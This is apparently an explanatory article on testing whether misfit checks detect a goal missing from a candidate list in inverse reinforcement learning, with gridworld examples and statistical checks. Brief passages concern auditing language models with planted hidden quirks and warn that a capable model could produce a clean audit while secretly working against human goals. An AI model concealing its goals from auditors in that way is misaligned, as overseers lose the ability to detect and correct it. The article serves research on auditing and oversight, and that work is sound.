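# Testing whether misfit checks notice a missing goal, using agents whose goals are known

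## What a misfit alarm is and how it can fail

A misfit alarm is a rule that signals when none of the goals an analyst is considering explains an agent's behavior well enough. Roboticists, cognitive scientists and auditors of AI systems all try to infer an agent's goal from its behavior, and they commonly start with a list of possible goals, called the candidate set. Standard methods rank the goals on this list, so if the true goal is missing, they still rank a wrong one first. A misfit alarm should signal when this happens. Its miss rate is the share of such cases in which it fails to signal, and measuring this rate requires agents whose goals are known.

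### Inferring a goal from behavior

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and looks for behavior that earns a high score. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) defines inverse reinforcement learning as trying to infer an agent's objective from its behavior. Cognitive scientists study much the same inference under the name inverse planning, which *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) traces to work that Baker and colleagues published in 2007 and 2009.

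Researchers often study the problem in a gridworld, a board of cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, showed people a maze in which a human and a robot set out to get one of four colored gems, and asked which gem the team wanted. They adapted the maze from a puzzle with locked doors and keys in Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. The example here uses a simpler board to keep the arithmetic easy. One agent starts in the center of an open nine-by-nine grid with a gem in each corner: red in the north-east, yellow in the south-east, blue in the south-west and green in the north-west. An observer sees the moves and must say which gem the agent wants.

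To do that, the observer needs an assumption about how wanting a gem turns into steps. Perfect efficiency is too brittle, because a single wasted step would then rule out the true goal. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational agent, which picks better actions exponentially more often than worse ones. Skalse and Abate count it among the three models on which most inverse reinforcement learning rests, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still adopts it as the standard one. The formula is

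P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′, g))

where s is the agent's current state, a is an action, g is a goal, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to the agent in that state. Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a and then heading for g as well as possible. On this board it is minus the number of steps in the whole trip. The parameter β stands for how reliably the agent chooses well. At zero the agent moves at random, and as β grows the agent comes close to never making a mistake.

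Suppose β is 1 and the agent wants the red gem. From the center, a step north or east brings it closer. A step south or west makes the trip two steps longer, so each of those steps is e⁻², or about 0.135, times as likely as a step north or east. The probabilities are therefore about 44% each for north and east and 6% each for south and west.

Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities of moves into probabilities of goals:

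P(g | moves) = P(moves | g) · P(g) / Σ P(moves | g′) · P(g′)

P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent has moved, and the left-hand side is the posterior, its probability after the agent's moves. The sum runs over the candidate set. Ying and colleagues start with equal weights on their four gems. For each new move, they multiply each gem's weight by the probability of that move if that gem is the goal, then divide by the sum of the weights.

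### How a wrong goal reaches 99%

Now suppose the agent wants the green gem. It walks four cells north to the edge of the board, then four cells west to the corner. One observer's list of possible goals includes all four gems, while another's leaves out green.

| Moves so far | Posterior with green on the list | Posterior with green off the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% each | 33% each |
| 4 north | green 50%, red 50% | red 99.9% |
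| 4 north, 2 west | green 98%, red 2% | red 99.3%, blue 0.6% |
| 4 north, 4 west | green over 99.9% | red 89%, blue 11% |

With the full list, the inference works well. The northward steps leave green and red equally likely, since a trip to either gem can begin that way, and the westward steps then show that the goal is green. With green off the list, the same northward steps raise red to 99.9%, because they are strong evidence against blue and yellow, and red is the only other candidate. After two more steps, directly away from the red gem, red is still at 99.3%. Even when the agent is in the green gem's corner, red is at 89%.

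The arithmetic is correct. Posterior probabilities must add up to one over the listed goals, so a goal that is not on the list gets none. The posterior depends only on how the candidates compare, and it would be the same if the walk were a thousand times less likely under all three gems. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) mentions this as a convenience, because the computation needs only the likelihood ratio between two reward functions. But it also means that a posterior cannot serve as a misfit alarm. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, make the same complaint about robots that learn from people. Even the methods that track uncertainty use each human input to decide which hypothesis is correct, without checking whether any of them is.

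The same thing happens outside toy boards. Klinger, Motta and colleagues (2021), in *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, simulated the wiring of a small piece of mouse brain under each of seven models and used a Bayesian procedure to infer which model had produced it. With all seven on the list, the posterior settled on the right one. When they removed the true model, the probability concentrated on one or two of the other six, generally ones that resembled the missing model. The experiment used a single run per model and tested a ranking rather than an alarm. Klinger and colleagues also find some reassurance in the result, since the models left with zero probability were nearly always the ones furthest from the truth, so the ranking could still help rule models out.

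Similarity is not even necessary. *Bayesian selection of misspecified models is overconfident* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) examined why Bayesian model selection gives implausibly high probabilities to particular evolutionary trees. When the models under comparison are all about equally wrong, the method tends to assign a high probability to one and reject the rest. Each new observation multiplies the odds between two models by some factor, so over a long data set the odds can move very far from even, although neither model is much better than the other.

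### The alarm and its two kinds of error

An alarm has to measure absolute fit, which is how probable the moves are under the leading candidate, however badly the other candidates do. On the top edge of the board the agent has three possible moves, and an agent that wants red goes west with probability 10.7%. The probability of three such steps in a row is 0.12%. A crude misfit alarm could therefore sound whenever the first three moves along the edge all go west. Statisticians have more general tools, such as the posterior predictive check, which compares the observed data with data simulated from the fitted model.

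Any such rule has four possible outcomes:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| True goal off the list | correct alarm | miss |
| True goal on the list | false alarm | correct silence |

The miss rate is how often the alarm stays silent when the true goal is off the list (the top row). Sensitivity, which statisticians call power, is one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is how often the alarm sounds when the true goal is on the list (the bottom row).

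The miss rate and the false-alarm rate mean little on their own, because an alarm that always sounds has a miss rate of zero and one that never sounds has a false-alarm rate of zero. An alarm that sounds at random in a fifth of all cases has a sensitivity and a false-alarm rate of 20%, and is useless. Two settings of the crude alarm show the trade-off between the two rates. Both apply to agents that have just walked north to the edge, with β at 1 throughout.

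| Alarm sounds if | False-alarm rate (agent wants red) | Miss rate (agent wants green, green off the list) |
|---|---|---|
| the first move along the edge is west | 10.7% | 21.3% |
| the first three moves are all west | 0.12% | 51.3% |

The same alarm would seem excellent if someone published only the 0.12%, and poor if they published only the 51.3%.

The two rates together also determine how much an analyst should be reassured when an alarm stays silent. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the true goal is missing from the list. That chance falls to 5.4% if the three-step alarm stays silent, and to 2.6% if the one-step alarm does. An analyst who does not know the miss rate cannot calculate these figures and is likely to be too reassured by silence.

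Some misses come from the situation, and no rule could avoid them. During the four steps north, an agent that wants green behaves just like one that wants red, so no rule can detect the difference. The westward walk begins in a diagnostic situation, one in which the held-out goal (the true goal, deliberately left off the list) and the best-fitting candidate predict different actions. Watching for longer helps only if such situations come up, and they may never come up. Skalse and Abate point out that several reward functions can lead to the same Boltzmann-rational behavior, in which case no amount of data will separate them.

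Other misses come from treating a missing goal as noise. The full eight-step walk is about ten times as probable for an agent that moves at random as for one that wants red with β at 1. An observer who is free to lower β can therefore still conclude that the agent wants red and attribute the steps west to carelessness. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) had a robot continually estimate β while a person walked nearby. They treated a low value as a sign that the robot's model was explaining her badly, whatever her actual rationality. Bobu and colleagues likewise took a low β as a hint that a person is correcting something the robot has no representation of. A falling β can reveal a misfit in this way, but it can also hide one if nobody has decided how low is too low.

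False alarms mostly come from the assumption about behavior instead. The Boltzmann model allows for occasional slips, but, as *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges, it does not account for systematically irrational agents. For example, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead may walk into a dead end and turn back even though its goal is on the list. Fisac and colleagues' walking experiments show how a false alarm can resemble a correct one. In one case, a person heads for a destination on the robot's list but steps around a coffee spill that is not in the robot's model. In another, she heads for a destination missing from the list. Her motion looks irrational under the robot's model both times. The alarm detects misfit, and a missing goal is only one cause of misfit.

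### Flagging a missing goal and naming it

Flagging that the true goal is missing from the list is different from naming that goal. On the board, three steps west give the observer good reason to flag a missing goal, but an observer who hasn't thought of the green gem must still do so to name it as the goal.

Bobu and colleagues' robot is in this position. A person pushes the arm because she wants it to stay further from her body, but the robot has a feature for distance to the table and none for distance to the person. Their method lets it work out that the push would be an inefficient way to change the distance to the table, so it learns little from the push. The robot does not find out what she wanted. Bobu and colleagues say that a robot should ideally identify such missing features, and that theirs does not.

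Naming can also happen without an alarm. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, studied language models with a hidden quirk from training, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. In one test, an auditor, itself a language model, reads a few of the model's answers and must either describe the quirk or conclude that there is none. A judge with access to the correct answer grades the description and gives partial credit for identifying only the quirk's topic. The auditor has no list of candidates that it could find incomplete, so a correct answer demonstrates naming but not flagging in the sense used above. An auditor that detects something odd but describes the wrong quirk fails the test, even though it was right that something was there.

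For this reason, the rate at which auditors fail to name the planted goal is not an alarm's miss rate, and it sets no upper or lower limit on that rate. If auditors name the goal in 40% of cases, an alarm run on the same cases could sound in all of them or in none.

The false-alarm rate for naming a hidden goal also has to be measured separately. Prasanna and colleagues put similar questions to a model with no planted quirk. When pressed to name a hidden goal, the model often made up a goal of maximizing user engagement or promoting its fictional developer. These made-up goals partly matched two of the fourteen quirks in the study. Without this control, some apparent confessions to those two quirks would have looked like stronger evidence than they were.

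### Why the agent's goal has to be known

Suppose an analyst runs a misfit alarm on an ordinary trained agent and it stays silent. The true goal may be on the list, or it may be missing and the alarm failed to go off. To tell which, the analyst would need to know the agent's true goal, which is what they set out to discover. Running the alarm on a thousand more agents of the same kind would show how often it stays silent, but not which of those silences belong in the right-hand column of the table. The problem may be worse with language models than with walkers on a grid, since Prasanna and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable model could produce a clean audit result while secretly working against human goals.

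Experimenters get round this by giving the agent a planted objective, a goal or behavior they have deliberately built in, and leaving it off the candidate set. They count how often the alarm stays silent. Then they put the goal back on the list and count how often the alarm goes off anyway, which gives the false-alarm rate. With human subjects, experimenters can plant the goal by instruction. Bobu and colleagues asked twelve people to correct one thing about a moving robot arm: its distance from the table, its distance from the person, or the angle of the cup it was carrying. They then reran the inference on the recorded pushes while changing which of these features the robot had, so they could use the same push to test cases with the goal on the list and off it.

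## The statistical checks behind the alarm, and why they miss

The crude alarm on the board depended on someone suspecting in advance that westward steps would matter. The posterior predictive check, a more general statistical tool, needs only a fitted model and a way to simulate data from it. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2024) traces the check to papers by Guttman in 1967 and Rubin in 1984.

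### The posterior predictive check, step by step

For an agent's behavior, the check goes as follows.

1. The analyst chooses a discrepancy statistic T, a number that can be computed from any trajectory. On the board, T could be the number of steps west.
2. The analyst fits the candidate goals to the recorded moves, which gives each goal a posterior probability.
3. A computer draws a goal from this posterior and simulates an agent with that goal, from the same starting square and for the same number of moves. It repeats this many times.
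4. The analyst computes T for the recorded trajectory and for every simulated one.
5. The p-value is the share of simulated trajectories in which T is at least as large as in the recording. If it falls below a threshold, commonly 5%, the alarm sounds.

In symbols, with y for the recorded trajectory and y_rep for a simulated one,

p = P( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y ), where P(y_rep | y) = Σ P(y_rep | g) · P(g | y)

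and the sum runs over the candidate set.

In one example, the agent wants the green gem and walks four cells north and then four west, with green left off the list of candidate goals and β set to 1. A simulated agent that wants red takes four or more steps west in eight moves less than 0.1% of the time, while one that wants blue does so 59% of the time. After the full walk, the posterior is 89% red and 11% blue, and weighting the two rates by it gives a p-value of about 6.7%. That is too high to set off the alarm, so the check fails to detect the missing goal.

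Nearly all of that 6.7% comes from blue. Before the agent turned west, blue had a probability of about 0.03%, and the four westward steps raised it to 11%. The analyst therefore tested those steps against a prediction that was partly based on them. Moran and colleagues call this the double use of the data.

A second identical walk would bring blue down to under 2%, the p-value would be no higher than that, and the alarm would sound. But more data do not help if the statistic is poor. If the analyst counts steps north instead of steps west, the p-value is 53%. The red and green gems are in mirror-image positions on this board, so an agent that wants red steps north as often as one that wants green, and no number of walks would reveal the difference.

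### Why the p-values crowd toward the middle

A p-value is calibrated if, when the model is correct, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An alarm with a 5% threshold then has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Posterior predictive p-values tend to stay away from both ends because the fitted model has already adapted to the data. Statisticians call such p-values conservative. The false-alarm rate may be well under 5%, but the alarm also misses more real misfit. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, credit Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura (2000) with the point that the check has good power only when the misfit is major.

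Moran and colleagues give an example in which the check fails completely. An analyst models n observations as Gaussian with unknown mean μ and known variance σ², and gives μ a Gaussian prior with mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². The data actually come from a Cauchy distribution, which also has a single central peak but has tails so heavy that the sample mean does not converge as the sample grows. The discrepancy statistic is the sample mean ȳ.

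The fitted model's best estimate of μ is a weighted average of the sample mean and the prior mean, ρₙȳ + (1 − ρₙ)μ₀, where ρₙ = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²/n). Simulated sample means scatter around this estimate with variance (1 + ρₙ)σ²/n. The p-value is therefore

p = 1 − Φ( (1 − ρₙ)(ȳ − μ₀) / √((1 + ρₙ)σ²/n) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. As n grows, ρₙ approaches 1. The numerator shrinks like 1/n and the denominator only like 1/√n, so the fraction goes to zero and p goes to 0.5.

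For example, let σ be 1, σ₀ be 10, μ₀ be 0 and n be 100. If the sample mean is 3, p is 0.499. If a few outliers raise the sample mean to 50, p is still 0.486. The check only compares the sample mean with an estimate the analyst computed from it, and the two are close whether or not the data are Gaussian. Moran and colleagues point out that checking the largest observation instead would have exposed the problem. In general, they say, the check is useless when the statistic is perfectly correlated with the fitted parameters.

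Recalibrating the p-value corrects the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate. Robins and colleagues, and later Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2006), proposed simulating many data sets from the model, computing a posterior predictive p-value for each, and seeing where the observed p-value falls among them. In the Gaussian example, Moran and colleagues show that the recalibrated p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both Gaussian and Cauchy data. With a 5% threshold, the alarm therefore sounds 5% of the time in both cases, which is no better than chance.

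Extra freedom in the model makes misfit even harder to detect. If the observer of the green walk may also lower β to zero, the simulated agents move at random and take four or more steps west about 11% of the time, compared with 6.7% before. The walk now looks less surprising because the model's predictions are less specific. Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, argues that expanding a Bayesian model generally tends to make its remaining misfit harder to detect, its parameters harder to pin down, or both. His theorem concerns bounds that he says may be loose, so this is a risk rather than a certainty for any given model.

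### Holding out some of the data

The holdout predictive check fits the model to one part of the data, y_obs, and tests it on the other, y_new:

p = P( T(y_rep) ≥ T(y_new) | y_obs, y_new )

Here the analyst holds out data rather than a goal. Moran and colleagues prove that with enough data this p-value is calibrated for a broad class of statistics. It also works in the Gaussian example. If the data are Gaussian, the means of the two halves get closer together as n grows. If they are Cauchy, the difference between the means has the same wide spread at every sample size, while the difference needed to reject the model shrinks toward zero. With σ at 1 and a 5% threshold, their formula gives a sensitivity of about 91% for 100 observations in each half and about 99% for 10,000.

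On the board, the result depends on which moves the analyst holds out.

| Check on the green walk, with green off the list | p-value | Alarm at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Steps north, all eight moves used twice | 53% | silent |
| Steps west, all eight moves used twice | 6.7% | silent |
| Steps west, fitted to the first four moves and tested on the last four | 0.014% | sounds |
| Steps west, fitted to the odd-numbered moves and tested on the even-numbered ones | 19% | silent |

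For the last row, the computer simulates each even-numbered move from the square where the agent actually stood. Splitting by time works because the first half contains no westward steps, so the fitted model assigns near-certainty to red and the second half contradicts it. Splitting by alternate moves puts two westward steps into the fitting data, which raises blue to 26%, and the check does worse than with no split.

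Li and Huggins found something similar in real data. They modeled delays of flights leaving New York in 2013 and checked one summary of the delays. The posterior predictive p-value was 0.132. When the held-out flights were interspersed in time among the fitted ones, the p-value was 0.626, but when the held-out flights all came later, it was 0.000 to three decimals.

Moran and colleagues also measured how often each check rejects a wrong model. They generated 1,000 observations of six features that depended on two hidden factors, partly through a square and a sine curve, and then fitted a model that allows only straight-line relationships. The posterior predictive check rejected this model 12.6% of the time and the holdout check 63.2% of the time, so their miss rates were 87.4% and 36.8%. These are among the clearest figures available, but they come from fitting a linear model to curved relationships.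 The experiment involved no agents or goals, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages when a goal is missing from a candidate set.

Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of a missing goal, and its results are less encouraging. They fitted topic models, which treat each document as a blend of a fixed number of topics, to 100,000 *New York Times* articles. With too many topics, the model began to memorize the articles. The holdout check started rejecting it beyond 200 topics, while the posterior predictive p-value stayed near 0.5 up to 1,000. But the holdout check did not reject the model when it had too few topics. Moran and colleagues saw the same in earlier work on mixtures with too few components, and explain that such a model spreads its predictions widely to cover the data, so even odd observations look unremarkable. A candidate set with a goal missing resembles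 a model with too few topics more than one with too many, whereas the holdout check's best results are against overfitting.

Moran and colleagues acknowledge that splitting the data can reduce power, because each part is smaller than the whole, and that the p-value depends on the particular split.

### When a single split is not enough

Li and Huggins arrived independently at the same check, which they call a single split predictive check, and proved that it has a limit. If the model gets the average value of the statistic wrong, the check's sensitivity approaches 100% as the data grow. But a fitted model can often match the average while being wrong about the spread. In the simplest cases, let ρ be the true standard deviation divided by the one the model assumes. At a 5% threshold, the sensitivity then approaches

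2Φ(−1.96 / ρ)

and stops there. When ρ is 1 this is 5%, the false-alarm rate. It gets close to 100% only when ρ is very large, and when ρ is below 1 it is less than 5%.

Their remedy is the divided split check. The analyst divides the data into k groups, runs a single split check within each group, and then uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the k p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the model is right. This test measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the expected one. Sixty p-values bunched around 0.4 are strong evidence of misfit, even though a single p-value of 0.4 is not. Li and Huggins prove that the sensitivity of the divided check approaches 100% as long as the individual p-values are not evenly spread in the long run. If the number of groups grows too quickly, the false-alarm rate is no longer controlled. For well-behaved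 models, they suggest setting k to about N to the power 0.49, where N is the number of observations. For 5,000 observations, that is about 65 groups of 77.

They tested this on simulated counts, again using the mean as the statistic. The model was a Poisson distribution, in which the variance must equal the mean, but the true counts were either more or less variable than that. The single-split column below follows from their formula, and the other two come from their simulations with up to 50,000 observations.

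| True variance relative to the model's (ρ²) | Single split, limit | Divided split | Posterior predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 89% | reaches 100% | 0% |
| 21 | 67% | reaches 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 38% | reaches 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 4% | stays below 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | reaches 100% | 0% |
| 0.2 | under 0.01% | reaches 100% | 0% |

In the first row, the counts are two hundred times as variable as the model allows, but the posterior predictive check never detects this because the analyst is checking the mean. When Li and Huggins checked the average of the squared counts instead, the detection rates of all three methods approached 100%. The last two rows are relevant to behavior too. A Boltzmann model with β set too low predicts more slips than the agent makes, so the data vary less than the model predicts, and a single split check may have almost no chance of detecting the misfit.

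The checks ranked similarly on real data. Li and Huggins fitted a simple model to the delays of 327,346 New York flights, cut the data into batches of 500 to 5,000, and ran every check on each batch. The model fails to capture the longest delays. With one statistic, the posterior predictive check had a sensitivity of 0%, the single split had about 50% at every batch size, and the divided split soon reached 100%. With a statistic based on squared errors, all the checks did well.

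No check is best in every case, though. Li and Huggins tried five statistics on 66 measurements of the speed of light from 1882, which include some extreme values that a Gaussian model cannot explain. The divided check found no misfit with any of the five statistics, because there were too few measurements to divide. A single split detected the misfit with the standard deviation (p = 0.000) but not with the highest values, while the posterior predictive check detected it with the highest values (p = 0.010). In one of their simulations with grouped data, where individual observations varied more than the model assumed, the posterior predictive check did better than all the split checks. An analyst with a handful of trajectories from one agent is closer to the speed-of-light case than to the flights.

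### Comparing two kinds of posterior

Splitting the data is also awkward when observations depend strongly on one another. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (Liu, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids splitting. It computes two posteriors from the same data and treats a large difference between their predictions as a sign of misfit.

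For goals, Q is a set of weights on the candidate goals, and KL measures how far Q has moved from the prior.

Ordinary posterior: choose Q to minimize −Σᵢ Σ_g Q(g) log P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g) + KL(Q, prior)

Predictive posterior: choose Q to minimize −Σᵢ log Σ_g Q(g) P(aᵢ | sᵢ, g) + KL(Q, prior)

The ordinary and predictive versions differ only in whether the logarithm is taken before or after averaging over goals. In the ordinary version, a goal must explain all the moves to keep its weight, while the predictive version lets different goals explain different moves. If one goal on the list explains everything, the two versions should give nearly the same posterior. If none does, a blend of goals may predict the moves better than any single one, and the predictive posterior stays spread out.

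The green walk shows the effect. When green is on the list, the ordinary posterior gives it over 99.9% and the predictive posterior gives it 97%. When green is off the list, the ordinary posterior gives red 89% and blue 11%, while the predictive posterior gives red 55% and blue 44%. In effect, the northward steps count as evidence for red and the westward steps as evidence for blue.

Liu and colleagues simulate many data sets from the fitted model and compute the difference for each, to decide how large a difference is too large. They tested this on three small regression problems (a quadratic, an S-shaped curve and a straight line), using data from the assumed model and then data from a different source. With data from a different source, the observed difference was far out in the tail of the simulated differences on all three problems. Their plots show that the test becomes more sensitive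 with more data and less sensitive with more parameters. They also prove that, for models that are linear in their parameters, the false-alarm rate approaches its nominal value under certain conditions, but they leave the question of when those conditions hold to future work.

In their main application, a simulated seismic survey, they reconstructed underground wave speeds from 256 travel times between 16 sensors. Maps drawn from the two posteriors looked almost identical when the model had the right sensor positions, but differed clearly when they gave it the wrong ones. They judged the maps by eye because repeating the simulations for a formal test would have taken too much computation. The demonstration covers only two cases and gives no miss rate.

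### Letting a language model choose the statistic

Choosing a good discrepancy statistic may matter more than the rest of the procedure, and it usually takes an expert. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, instead. The model reads a description of the data set and the code of the statistical model, then writes discrepancy statistics as short Python functions. The system uses simulated data to compute a p-value for each function. Testing many statistics makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance, so the system also applies a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter in proportion to the number of statistics tested.

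To measure both kinds of error, Li and colleagues built six pairings of data and model, some with the true model and some with one that lacked an important feature. In one pairing, the data came from a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution and the model was Gaussian. They generated 20 data sets for each pairing and had the language model propose 24 statistics each time. They used the mean and variance as a baseline. In their plotted curves, CriticAL detected more of the wrong models than the baseline at every false-alarm rate, and its false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. For the heavy-tailed data, the language model proposed kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, which is the kind of statistic needed in the Gaussian and Cauchy example.

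A smaller experiment distinguishes detecting a misfit from identifying its cause. Li and colleagues simulated radon readings that depended on uranium levels and the floor of the house, then left the floor out of the statistical model. Of the language model's 20 critiques, five passed the significance test. Four of these correctly named the floor as the missing variable. The fifth correctly noted that the statistical model got the range of the readings wrong, but did not identify the cause. However, the language model had been told about the data set's columns, which included the floor, so it could pick the answer from a short list. An analyst looking for a missing goal cannot do this.

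When CriticAL uses posterior predictive simulations, it still fits and tests on the same data, so a better statistic reduces the double-use problem but doesn't remove it. As with the other methods, the models in these tests lacked a variable or a feature of a distribution, never an agent's goal.

### What a pass is worth

Statisticians disagree about how much these weaknesses matter. Critics hold that the posterior predictive p-value is underpowered, which would make passing the check weak evidence that the model fits. Li and Huggins cite Bayarri and Berger (2000) among those who found that convenient general-purpose checks are often badly calibrated. Bayarri and Berger's alternative, the partial predictive check, removes the discrepancy statistic's influence from the fit before testing. However, Moran and colleagues note that it can be difficult to compute and needs a new calculation for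 every statistic.

According to Cademartori, some Bayesians reply that the p-value has a clear meaning regardless of how it would behave over repeated data sets. It is the probability, under the fitted model, of data at least as extreme as those observed. This seems right, but Cademartori argues that one can also define a loss of power without repeated data sets, so the reply does not solve the problem.

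A better defense is that many people who run these checks assume every model is wrong somewhere and want to know what to fix next, not whether to accept or reject the model. Li and Huggins accept part of this, saying that insensitivity to small deviations can be a benefit when they are almost inevitable. CriticAL provides some evidence for the approach. When Li and colleagues gave its critiques of expert-written models to another language model for revision, the revised model predicted better than the original, by more than two standard errors, on 82% of the data sets.

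How far this defense applies to a misfit alarm depends on how the analyst uses it. A conservative check is good enough if the analyst treats an alarm as a reason to look for a goal to add to the list. But if the analyst concludes that the list is complete because no alarm went off, the miss rate matters most, because the analyst is using the check to accept a model.

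## How a held-out goal test is built and scored

A held-out goal test measures the miss rate with planted objectives, leaving each one off the candidate set in turn.

### Leaving out one goal at a time

1. The experimenters choose a set of goals and build one or more agents for each.
2. They record every agent in the same situations, for the same number of moves.
3. They run the inference on each recording with every goal on the list. These runs are the controls, and any alarm in them is a false alarm.
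4. They use some of the controls to choose a threshold, for example one at which the alarm sounds in at most 5% of them. They measure the false-alarm rate on the rest.
5. They take one agent's goal off the list, fit the remaining goals to the same recording, and apply the alarm with the threshold unchanged.
6. They put the goal back and repeat step 5 for the next agent. The miss rate is the share of these runs in which the alarm stays silent.

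The board has four gems, and each agent's list of candidate goals leaves out the gem that agent wants. For an agent that wants green, the list is red, yellow and blue.

Step 4 splits the controls because a threshold looks more accurate on the cases used to choose it than it would on new ones. The step also requires a fair number of controls, because one false alarm in 20 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from 0.1% to 25%.

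The controls have to match the held-out runs in everything except the list, because an alarm reacts to misfit from any cause. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives an example in a gridworld with lava. A simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal square, so she takes a long one that crosses lava. The robot assumes that she also considered a route that avoids the lava and never reaches the goal, so it comes to a badly wrong belief about what she wants, even though her true reward function is among its hypotheses. Freedman and colleagues did not run an alarm, but one that sounded here would falsely indicate a missing goal, and only a control would reveal the error.

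The test should also record which goal the inference ranked highest on each control. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a very mild error in the assumed link between goals and behavior can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward function. In their setup, the wrong reward function reproduces the observed behavior exactly, so there is no misfit for an alarm to detect. An alarm that doesn't go off on a control has therefore given the correct result, but the inference may still have picked the wrong goal.

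### How well the experimenters know the goal

The test is only as good as the experimenters' knowledge of the true goal, and this varies a lot between kinds of agent.

When an agent plans using a reward written in code, its goal is known and doesn't have to be inferred. Freedman and colleagues wrote their simulated person's reward as a weighted sum of contact with lava, reaching the goal square, and a penalty for every step. The program then picked the best available route under those weights.

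Experimenters who train a neural network on a reward know what they rewarded, but not necessarily what the network learned. Suppose the red gem was in the north-east corner of every training board. A network that learned to head north-east would earn as much reward as one that learned to find red gems. The experimenters can tell the two apart by moving the gem, but only if they think to do so, and there may be other differences they don't think of.

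A language model trained to show a behavior is an even weaker case. It may show the behavior only on prompts that resemble its training data, or show it without having a real goal. Experimenters therefore need to check that the planted behavior is present before they count any misses.

Errors of this kind bias the miss rate. For example, an alarm might have a true miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. If a fifth of the agents never picked up the planted goal and behave just as the best remaining candidate predicts, the alarm will stay silent on 95% of those agents. The measured miss rate is then 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 95% = 43%. The bias can also make the measured miss rate too low. If the agents learned a third goal that fits the list very badly, the alarm will sound for nearly all of them. These agents would also raise the false-alarm rate measured on the controls, because their real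 goal would be missing from the full list too, and correct alarms would count as false ones.

### A worked example with twenty junctions

An agent passes 20 junctions. At each one it either goes the way the best candidate goal predicts or departs from it. The candidate allows for some carelessness and predicts a departure 10% of the time, independently at each junction. If that candidate is the true goal, the probability of k departures is

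P(k) = C(20, k) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k junctions out of 20. For zero to four departures this gives 12.2%, 27.0%, 28.5%, 19.0% and 9.0%, which add up to 95.7%. An alarm that sounds at five or more departures therefore has a false-alarm rate of 4.3%. Lowering the threshold to four would raise that to 13.3%.

Now the experimenters have left the true goal off the list. This goal raises the departure rate to 90% at four of the junctions and makes no difference at the other 16. The agent departs 5.2 times on average, compared with twice under the candidate goal. The alarm fails to go off if the agent departs four times or fewer.

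| Departures at the four diagnostic junctions | Probability | Chance that the other 16 keep the total at four or less | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65.6% | 18.5% | 12.2% |
| 3 | 29.2% | 51.5% | 15.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 78.9% | 3.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 0.4% | 93% | 0.3% |
| Total | | | 31.3% |

The alarm misses the held-out goal about 31% of the time, even though the agent nearly always behaves differently at the junctions that matter. If the goal made no difference at any junction, the alarm would sound only by chance, in 4.3% of cases, and miss the other 96%.

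Most of the 31% comes from the 16 junctions where the goals agree. Departures at those junctions are noise, and the threshold has to be high enough to allow for them. An alarm that counts only the four diagnostic junctions and sounds at two or more departures has a 0.4% probability of a miss. Its false-alarm rate is 5.2%, only slightly higher than before.

### When the analyst fits the noise rate too

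So far the 10% departure rate was fixed in advance. In practice an analyst may not know how careless the agent is and may estimate the rate from the same recording. If there are five departures, the estimated rate is 25%, and an agent with that rate makes five or more departures 59% of the time, so the total doesn't look unusual. The same happens with any other total, because the prediction changes to match it. This double use of the data means that a check based on the total can no longer flag a misfit.

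The location of the departures is still informative. The average total of 5.2 corresponds to a fitted rate of 26%, and at that rate the probability of departing at all four diagnostic junctions is 0.26⁴, or 0.5%. But fitting the rate weakens this test too. Suppose the alarm sounds when the probability of seeing at least the observed number of departures at the four junctions is 5% or less. With the rate fixed at 10%, three departures trigger the alarm, and it fails to detect the missing goal 5.2% of the time. With a fitted rate, the miss rate rises to about 20% and the false-alarm rate falls from 0.4% to 0.2%, so the threshold is too strict. Setting the threshold on the controls or estimating the agent's carelessness from separate recordings corrects some of this.

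The same problem arises in robotics. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) says that perhaps the biggest limitation of its method is that it can mistake a missing objective for slight noise. This is more likely when the robot has a rich set of hypotheses, because one of them will probably fit. A single demonstration is then not enough to detect the missing objective.

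### Keeping the goal from whoever picks the statistic

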